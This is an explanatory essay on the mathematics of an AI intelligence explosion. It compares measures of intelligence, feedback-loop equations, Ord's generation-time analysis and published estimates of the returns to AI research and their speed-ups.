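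In *The AI Cargo Cult*, WIRED's version of his essay, Kelly (2017) recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. But levels may be like Elo points, with each one multiplying what a system can do, and nobody can tell without a way to compare the levels.

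At chess, "10,000 times better" can be defined as a lead of 1,600 rating points. The best grandmasters are rated around 2,800, about that far ahead of a modest club player rated 1,200. Such players rarely meet, so the exact odds are an extrapolation. Still, two humans can differ by Son's factor of 10,000 at chess, and the weaker one can often follow the stronger one's moves with some explanation.

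### A general measure with a maximum

Chess is only one skill. To say that a machine is so many times more *intelligent*, Son would need a measure that covers every kind of task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007, and it is the measure that Genewein and colleagues use to define Universal AI. It gives a score to any "agent", meaning anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return:

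Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a person or a program.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a task, that a computer could run.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
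- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for all the environments.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, but the total score is finite. Legg and Hutter's weights add up to no more than 1, just as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never passes 1. The Kraft inequality guarantees this because Legg and Hutter count only programs written so that none is the beginning of another. Since an agent's reward in any environment is also at most 1, its score can't be higher than 1. The best possible score is somewhat lower, because some environments give little reward whatever the agent does.

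"Infinitely smart" therefore has no meaning on this measure. Saying that one agent is several times smarter than another is meaningful, because a score of zero means earning no reward anywhere, but the multiple is limited. If a person scored 0.01, nothing could be more than 100 times as intelligent as that person. Son's claim that AI will be a thousand times smarter by any definition would be false on this measure unless people score below 0.001.

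A small gap in scores could still matter a great deal. An environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a millionth as much toward the score, and most of what people care about, such as designing a drug, would take a very long program to describe. A machine that could do everything people can and also cure most diseases might score only a tiny fraction more than a person. So a maximum score doesn't show that people are near the practical limits of intelligence.

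Researchers disagree about whether the measure is a good one. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify which language to use. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer can run, however foolish, gets almost the maximum score under some choice of language. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Such languages may be contrived, but there is no agreed definition of a "natural" one to use instead.

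The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Researchers can only estimate it by testing agents on a sample of environments. The formula ignores how much computing power an agent uses, so an agent that needs a planet-sized computer to choose each move gets the same score as one that makes the same choices on a phone. Some researchers think this leaves out the most important part of intelligence. François Chollet, for example, would measure how efficiently a system learns.

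### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

A system can score infinitely high on some measures without being anything like a god. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. A system that gets 99% of its answers right makes one mistake in every 100 answers on average. At 99.99%, it makes one in every 10,000. At 100%, it never makes a mistake, so the average time between mistakes is infinite. A pocket calculator that always adds two-digit numbers correctly already has an infinite mean time between failures on that task. Similarly, if Son's superintelligence reduced traffic accidents to zero, the roads would be infinitely safer by his way of counting.

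Ord compares this to an episode in physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, a quantity goes to infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from Schwarzschild's coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there. They call it a "coordinate singularity". The infinity at the centre is different, because no change of coordinates removes it.

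The same check works for measures of AI. A program with an infinite Elo rating would also have infinite odds of winning, so switching between those two scales doesn't remove the infinity. Switching to the share of games won does, because the program would win 100% of its games. When a graph of AI progress heads towards infinity, another sensible measure of the same ability may reach a finite maximum at that point.

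One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself may need only a few minutes. In March 2025, METR put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

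Ord describes the growth since then as exponential or perhaps faster. By August 2026, when he was writing, the main difficulty was finding long enough tasks. The longest tasks in METR's set took people 16 hours, or about two working days, and METR said the test could not estimate horizons beyond that. So in late 2026 METR can't tell with this test whether a model above that level has a horizon of three days or three months.

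But if METR had an endless supply of longer tasks, Ord points out, the horizon could go to infinity for the same reason that mean time between failures does. If a model has the same chance of ruining a task in each hour of work, and gets through 99% of those hours safely, its horizon is about 69 hours, because 0.99 to the 69th power is about one half. At 99.9% the horizon is about 690 hours, and at 99.99% it is about 6,900. Raising the hourly success rate by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.99%, therefore makes the horizon a hundred times longer, and raising it to 100% makes the horizon infinite.

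An employer might pay a great deal for that last percentage point, since it would turn an assistant that needs checking into one that can finish a year-long project. But an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. According to Ord, the model might still be less intelligent than a person, because it might lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the test doesn't measure. And another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

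Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems where a program can check the answer, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Effective compute could then go to infinity in a mathematical model of the explosion while the AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

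### Intelligence with many dimensions

Kelly has a more basic objection to all of these numbers. He argues that intelligence is not one thing, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, he says, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A calculator is better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine has a far better memory. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that are different from ours but not above them.

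Whether one mind is smarter than another often depends on which abilities we count. Suppose a person scores 5 out of 10 at mathematics, 5 at writing and 5 at planning, and a machine scores 10, 6 and 2. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics could reasonably call the machine smarter, and someone who cares mostly about planning could reasonably disagree.

Now suppose that the machine scores 9, 6 and 7. It beats the person at everything, so it comes out ahead however much weight each skill gets. "Smarter" then has a clear meaning, even without agreement on how to combine the three dimensions of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works like this, since it requires a lead in practically every field, though not in skills that don't matter.

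Kelly's objection is a stronger one against the multiples. If the scores can be compared as ratios at all, the machine in the second example is 1.8 times as good as the person at mathematics, 1.2 times as good at writing and 1.4 times as good at planning. Combining these into a single figure requires deciding how much weight to give each. Alexandr Wang's warning about AI 1,000 times smarter than people in every field doesn't require that decision, but the same multiple can't hold for games such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly.

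Kelly also denies that one system will ever beat people at everything. Engineers always face trade-offs, he argues, so a machine that does everything can't match machines built for one purpose. In two hundred years of industry, nobody has built a machine that outdoes an average person at every physical task. This argument is reasonable for machines with the same budget, but a general-purpose machine with a larger budget can beat older specialised ones. A modern phone calculates faster than a 1970s pocket calculator and keeps better time than a mechanical watch. A superintelligence could likewise lose at chess to a dedicated program and still beat every person, and Bostrom's definition compares it only with people.

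## How the feedback loop works and when its equations reach infinity

Some equations for an intelligence explosion reach infinity on a definite date. Whether they do depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one and how long each improvement takes.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose an AI company has fully automated its research and cannot get any more chips. Copies of its current model search for better algorithms. When they find some, each copy needs less compute, so the same chips can run more copies, and this larger workforce searches for the next improvement. But the copies have already found the easiest improvements, so the next one takes more work. The outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

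Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which all AI progress consists of writing papers. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly, which Forethought calls a "fizzle".

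Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, each three quarters as long as the one before. Each doubling takes a quarter of the time left before month eight, so there is always time for another, and by month eight efficiency has doubled infinitely many times. In the case between these two, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

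### The standard equation

Economists and AI forecasters often write the loop as a differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

- A is the level of AI, such as its efficiency.
- dA/dt is how fast that level is rising.
- k is a constant that sets the pace at the start.
- p is the growth exponent. It determines how much a higher level of AI speeds up further progress. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If p is 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast.

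The table shows the level of AI for three values of p, starting from 1 and with k set to 1 per year.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30.4 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three columns are hard to tell apart with rough measurements. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the level eventually passes any given number but is never infinite. When p is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

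The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that if the exponent is (n + 1)/n, the level at time t is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite when t reaches n. An exponent of 1.2 is 6/5, so n is 5 and the level becomes infinite in year 5. An exponent of 2 brings this forward to year 1, and an exponent of 1.01 delays it until year 100. Any exponent above 1 makes the level infinite at some finite time.

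Growth of this kind is usually called "hyperbolic", after the hyperbola. With an exponent of 2, the level is 1/(1 − t), and its graph is a hyperbola, like that of y = 1/x. Ord prefers the broader term "singular growth" for any growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date, because some such curves are not hyperbolas.

### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology grows:

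dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. It is greater than 0, and the larger it is, the more each advance adds to the difficulty of the next.

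If the number of researchers is constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of real technology to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

Automated research changes the equation because better AI increases the number of researchers. The amount of AI labour is the compute that a company gives to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its AI, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

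dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the standard equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, when the benefit of a larger workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

Researchers usually try to estimate a different number, the returns to research effort, or r. This is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Jones's model r is λ/β, so the two numbers are related by:

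p − 1 = β × (r − 1)

The values of r and p are equal at the threshold of 1 but generally differ elsewhere. In Forethought's explosive example, the researchers never duplicate each other's papers, so λ is 1. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so β is about 0.58. This gives an r of about 1.7 and a p of about 1.4. In the example that fizzles, r is about 0.63 and p is about 0.42.

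Two loops can also have the same r but different values of p. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2 but p is only 1.25. So an estimate of r shows whether a loop would speed up, but not how sharply. This is easy to miss because Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent p.

An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought considers a loop with an r of 0.7 in which efficiency first doubles in one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but AI still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

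Other feedback can help a loop cross the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which research in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. If these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads the simulated economy to a mathematical singularity within six years.

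### Why efficiency is not enough

The standard equation counts AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds it implausible and builds a model that separates efficiency from capability.

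In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of compute. The company's staff and compute are fixed.

Suppose efficiency rises without limit but AI can never do more than 90% of the tasks. The company's staff can all move to the remaining 10%, so ten times as many people work on each of those tasks as before. If extra work on one task could not make up for a shortage on another, research would go at most ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI were running. Under Tadepalli's preferred assumption, which is more generous, the limit is about 370 times. With either limit, growth eventually slows as ideas keep getting harder to find.

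Now suppose AI learns to do nearly every task but never becomes more efficient. If the company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 1,000, its workforce can never exceed the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. New capabilities only spread the same compute over more tasks. Growth slows here too, because a workforce of fixed size faces harder and harder problems.

A software intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions:

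- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the level of AI rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) percent. σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as in the standard equation. The slower kind of improvement determines the overall pace in the long run, so no amount of extra efficiency can make up for a shortage of capability, or the reverse.

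Forethought starts its analysis from the moment when AI can do all the work of AI research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never gets that far, because some share of the tasks always requires people. An explosion can still happen if that share shrinks towards zero fast enough, and the level of AI then becomes infinite by a finite date.

Tadepalli's model partly keeps the assumption he criticises. He counts an AI model that writes better code with the same compute as more efficient, so quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a single task. He also considers only the compute that runs the automated researchers. A company could meet both conditions and still run short of compute for experiments or for training the next model.

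### Improvement comes in steps

All these equations assume that AI improves smoothly, with each tiny improvement immediately helping to produce the next. Ord points out that real feedback takes time to go round the loop. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe the howl well. In AI research, a step can take months or years, because a company has to design and train a better model before that model can do research.

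This delay can remove the infinity. In the standard equation with an exponent of 2, the level of AI rises at a rate equal to its own square. Starting from 1, it becomes infinite after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, each raising the level by its current square, the level goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but after one year, when the smooth version is infinite, the level is only 2. It stays finite at every later date, because only a finite number of steps have happened by then and each has added a finite amount.

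Ord uses the term "generation time", by analogy with the spread of a disease, for how long one trip round the loop takes. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many trips can happen by any given date, so the level of AI stays finite however large the improvements are. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

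The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The generation time approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit. The first million trips take about 14 years, and a large enough number would take a thousand. If each trip instead takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years.

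Ord puts this into a theorem. If AI improves in steps, its level becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if both of these are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. The improvements add up to infinity. This is the "boundlessness condition".

If the first condition fails, only finitely many trips happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so AI's level is still finite on that date. If the second fails, even infinitely many trips keep AI's level below some finite ceiling. If both conditions hold, all the trips are over by a finite date, and together they take AI past every finite level.

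Neither condition can make up for the other, and how quickly the trips get shorter matters most. In one of Ord's examples, each trip multiplies the level of AI by 2 to the power of that level, which soon produces numbers too large to write out. But the trips take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, so the level is never infinite. In another, the improvements get smaller, adding 1, then ½, then ⅓. The trips shorten only slightly faster than in the first example, with the nth trip's length proportional to 1/n^1.01, yet this loop reaches infinity after about 100 years.

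The doubling time, which is how long AI takes to double its level at its current pace, can shrink towards zero without the level ever reaching infinity. In the example with yearly steps, the fifth step multiplies the level by 1,807, which is equivalent to doubling about once a month, and the doubling time keeps shrinking after that. The level still stays finite after any number of years, because each trip around the loop takes a full year.

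Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes to a similar conclusion using a smooth equation with a delay. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a "reproduction number", as epidemiologists do for a virus. When it is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If the number is 2, the extra gain can at most double in each cycle, however much research the company does. More staff or chips can bring growth closer to that limit, but exceeding it requires a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

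There may also be limits to what a larger workforce can do within one cycle. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that in the usual models a company can make progress as fast as it likes by hiring enough researchers. But he gives the hypothetical example of a robot factory where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one set of changes before they know what to change next. AI experiments also have steps that must be done in order, and a million AI researchers would need a way to avoid repeating each other's work.

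Better tools for dividing up and coordinating research can raise this limit. What happens then depends on how quickly the tools improve:

- If they keep up with the growth of the workforce, the usual equations still hold.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

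Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects to forecasts that leave this limit out, especially forecasts of when the explosion will happen, and he says hardly anyone has tried to measure the limit.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but the equation leaves out some faster-than-exponential curves that never do. The time AI takes to improve by a small amount is that amount divided by the current speed of progress. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity, if the total is finite. With an exponent of 1.2, the total is five years. But if the speed of progress is proportional to A × log(A), the total is infinite, even though the growth rate keeps rising.

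Moravec gives an equation of this kind, dA/dt = A × (1 + log A), where log is the natural logarithm. Its solution is a "double exponential", in which the exponent grows exponentially. The table compares it with the standard equation, both starting from 1.

| Years | Standard equation, p = 1.2 | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 595 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 194 million |
| 4 | 3,125 | about 2 × 10^23 |
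| 5 | infinite | about 10^64 |

For nearly all of the five years, the curve that never reaches infinity is far above the one that does. So knowing that an equation has a singularity is very little help in predicting how advanced AI would be at any time before the singularity.

Ord notes that Kurzweil, probably the person most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred the double exponential because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes growth that becomes infinite at a finite time from growth that is merely faster than exponential, and uses "singularity" only for the first.

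With smooth equations, only a narrow range of curves grows faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in a finite time, and Ord says he would have treated them as a footnote. When AI improves in steps, we should expect this kind of growth. Any loop in which a higher level of AI brings a more than proportionally larger improvement will produce it, unless the generation time shrinks to zero.

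Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will reach infinity, because it could always speed up or slow down later. Suppose that a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year but would never become infinite. Someone who knew only the standard equation would wrongly conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity. Ord thinks that measured returns above the threshold are still some evidence for an explosion, and he suggests that companies should also have to report their generation times.

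### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI research began, seems to have been the first person to calculate a date for the infinity. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he imagined that people had built enough AI to match the world's community of computer scientists. When he wrote, the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he reasoned that doubling the number of scientists would shorten this to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same budget would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. With a yearly budget of 10 million dollars, his equations reached what he called the "infinity point" after about 11 years.

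Solomonoff didn't take this literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that the weak point in his was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. He still thought the scientific community could very likely grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, computers and the century's other great inventions in a single year.

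Moravec (1999) reached a similar result in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed. This led to a singularity. He suspected that the assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. The singularity remained when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but when computing power was simply proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential and there was no singularity.

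Ord gives a simpler version of Solomonoff's model that shows the role of generation time. In it, AI researchers running on computers take two years to double the computers' speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. The doublings end in months 24, 36, 42, 45 and so on, and infinitely many are complete by month 48.

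Now suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The first five doublings happen as before and end after 46.5 months, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every doubling after it. At month 48, when the original model reaches infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. At month 60, they are about 262,000 times as fast.

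The choice of one month is arbitrary. The next table shows what happens with other minimum times.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at month 48 | Speed at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 16 times |

Any minimum doubling time, even one second, removes the infinity, but its length still matters. If the minimum is a month, computers get 4,096 times faster every year once they reach it, whereas if it is a year, they get twice as fast every year, which would be impressive but not very different from what people have seen before. To forecast an explosion, it is more useful to know how short the loop can get than whether the equation has a singularity.

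### What would happen instead of infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, but he doesn't think this makes the equations useless. People accept exponential growth as a good description of the early stages of many processes that later level off, such as population growth. Singular growth could likewise describe part of an intelligence explosion. It might fit for only a few months, but AI could improve a great deal in that time.

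Some cycles of the feedback loop are much shorter than others. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades to design, while a better method for the main stage of training might take months. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but a company that improved only those and not the model itself would probably soon run out of useful changes. Forethought is more optimistic about speeding up the slower cycles, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient and could keep shortening them. Ord agrees that training could get much faster, but expects it to eventually reach a minimum time.

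If he is right, an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do nearly all the research, and AI improves exponentially at roughly its historical pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research. The generation time falls from human speeds towards machine speeds, and growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each trip still improves AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
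4. AI approaches some upper limit, and progress slows until it levels off.

The later part of this path is an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Ord thinks the third phase is quite plausible but not certain, because each trip around the loop might not keep producing the same percentage improvement. The upper limit might be the best possible intelligence or something more ordinary, such as the limits of silicon chips or neural networks.

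Burtsev also expects the self-amplifying phase to end. As researchers use up the possibilities of one approach to AI, further improvements get harder to find, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new approach could push it back up, so rapid growth might later resume.

AI progress could be dangerous without being infinite or even super-exponential. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up could be enough, because safety research, discussion inside the companies and society's ability to respond would probably not speed up as much. Each new model might also be so much more capable than the last that people couldn't learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before far more powerful ones arrived.

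## How large a speed-up the evidence supports

Researchers have two ways to estimate a finite speed-up from an intelligence explosion. They can estimate r, the returns to research effort, from the history of AI and calculate what a fully automated research loop would do, or they can measure how much faster an AI company is already progressing. In late 2026, the estimates of r were too close to the threshold of 1 to show whether the loop would keep speeding up. An outside assessment of Anthropic estimated that it was progressing about twice as fast as before.

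### A year of progress in five weeks

The September 2026 white paper by Chan, Hinton and others makes one of the more dramatic forecasts. According to 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper estimates r at about 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. If AI took over all AI research and returns of that size continued, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

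The standard model of the loop allows a rough check if we assume that the stock of chips is fixed, researchers never duplicate each other's work, and efficiency initially doubles every six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace.

| r | Years until the pace is tenfold | Rise in efficiency by then | Years until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.9 | 1,000,000 times | 4.3 |
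| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1,000 times | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 130 times | 1.5 |

The paper's estimate of a year and a half matches the top of its range for r. At the bottom of the range, the same speed-up takes almost four years and requires AI to become a million times as efficient, which may not be possible. All these times would be shorter if the pace of research jumped when AI took over.

In every row, the pace reaches tenfold after nine tenths of the time to infinity has passed. With an r of 1.9, the equation gives a pace of a year of progress in five weeks, then an infinite level of AI about eight weeks later. A forecaster can believe the first result without the second, because the first only requires the equation to hold until the pace is tenfold.

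The forecast also depends on a very large workforce. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and GovAI estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. This assumes that the AI is as good as a top human researcher and costs about as much to run as today's leading models. Progress would speed up by less than the workforce grows. If duplicated effort means that four times as many researchers only double the pace, a thousand times as many would raise it about 32-fold, and less if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

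### How much of the research AI already does

Full automation is the largest assumption in these forecasts, and AI companies' own reports are the main evidence on how close it is. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude could complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

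AI's share of the research work rose 26-fold in five months, from 1% to 26%, but it can rise less than fourfold from here because a share can't exceed 100%. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up if AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold speed-up if it does 99%, so most of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest.

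Another of Anthropic's figures points to a larger effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as one from before 2025, when people wrote most of the code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

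*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027, and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Even if this is right, what the loop would do afterwards depends on r.

### Estimating the returns to research effort

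The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, as Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. If efficiency doubles every six months while research effort doubles every year, r is 2. If research effort doubles every four months instead, r is about 0.67 and an automated loop would slow down.

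Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in 2025. For efficiency, they collected studies of how much less compute a system needed to match an earlier system's performance. The results varied widely:

- In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every 15 months.
- In language translation, it doubled every four to six months.
- In the computer game Dota, it doubled every 25 days.
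- For language models, the compute needed for training halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, though part of this came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

Eth and Davidson chose about six months as a compromise between the two figures for language models. They measured research effort mainly by the number of people in the field. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1.

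This ratio is only as reliable as the efficiency figure in its numerator. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the gains directly by training small models with each year's published methods and each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years. That is one doubling every 13 months, less than half of Forethought's rate. This slower rate would roughly halve r for the same growth in research effort.

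Gains measured on small models may be too low, however, because many new methods help large models more. This is also a problem for estimates of r. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a much larger one 4 times as efficient. A company that discovers the method and then buys more chips will credit the whole fourfold gain to research. In a software intelligence explosion there would be few extra chips, so the gain would be smaller than estimates based on past data.

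Davidson considers a case in which a company triples its training compute in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about threefold. At the old amount of compute, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. This lowers the estimated growth rate of efficiency, and so r, by about a sixth. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow, so he thinks the real bias is small. But a correction of a sixth would lower an r of 1.07 to 0.89.

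That matters because 1.07 is the central estimate in Tadepalli's paper of October 2026. Tadepalli estimates two kinds of returns, since his model requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability:

- **Efficiency returns** are 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The calculation takes in published estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed set of tasks falls, and compares this with the growth in research inputs.
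- **Capability returns** are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For this, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, and data on how long people take to do various tasks. He assumes that very long tasks follow a pattern in which each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the tasks that are still too long for AI.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew a value for each input at random from its plausible range, checked whether the resulting loop would explode, and repeated this many times. The loop exploded in 49% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress made the most difference. The loop never exploded in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten.

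The 49% is a probability that growth would keep accelerating with compute and staff fixed, and it doesn't measure how large the explosion would be. In Tadepalli's model, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent in the long run, where r is the lower of the two returns. Doubling the growth rate would take about a 20,000-fold increase in cumulative research if r is 1.07, but only about a 60% increase if r is 2.52. Both cases count as explosions, but people might never notice the acceleration in the first. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the true probability could be lower than 49%.

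### How big an explosion might be

Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the size of the speed-up in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their estimate depends on r, on how much faster progress becomes at the moment AI takes over the research, and on how much better AI software can get before it reaches its limits. Those limits keep the result finite.

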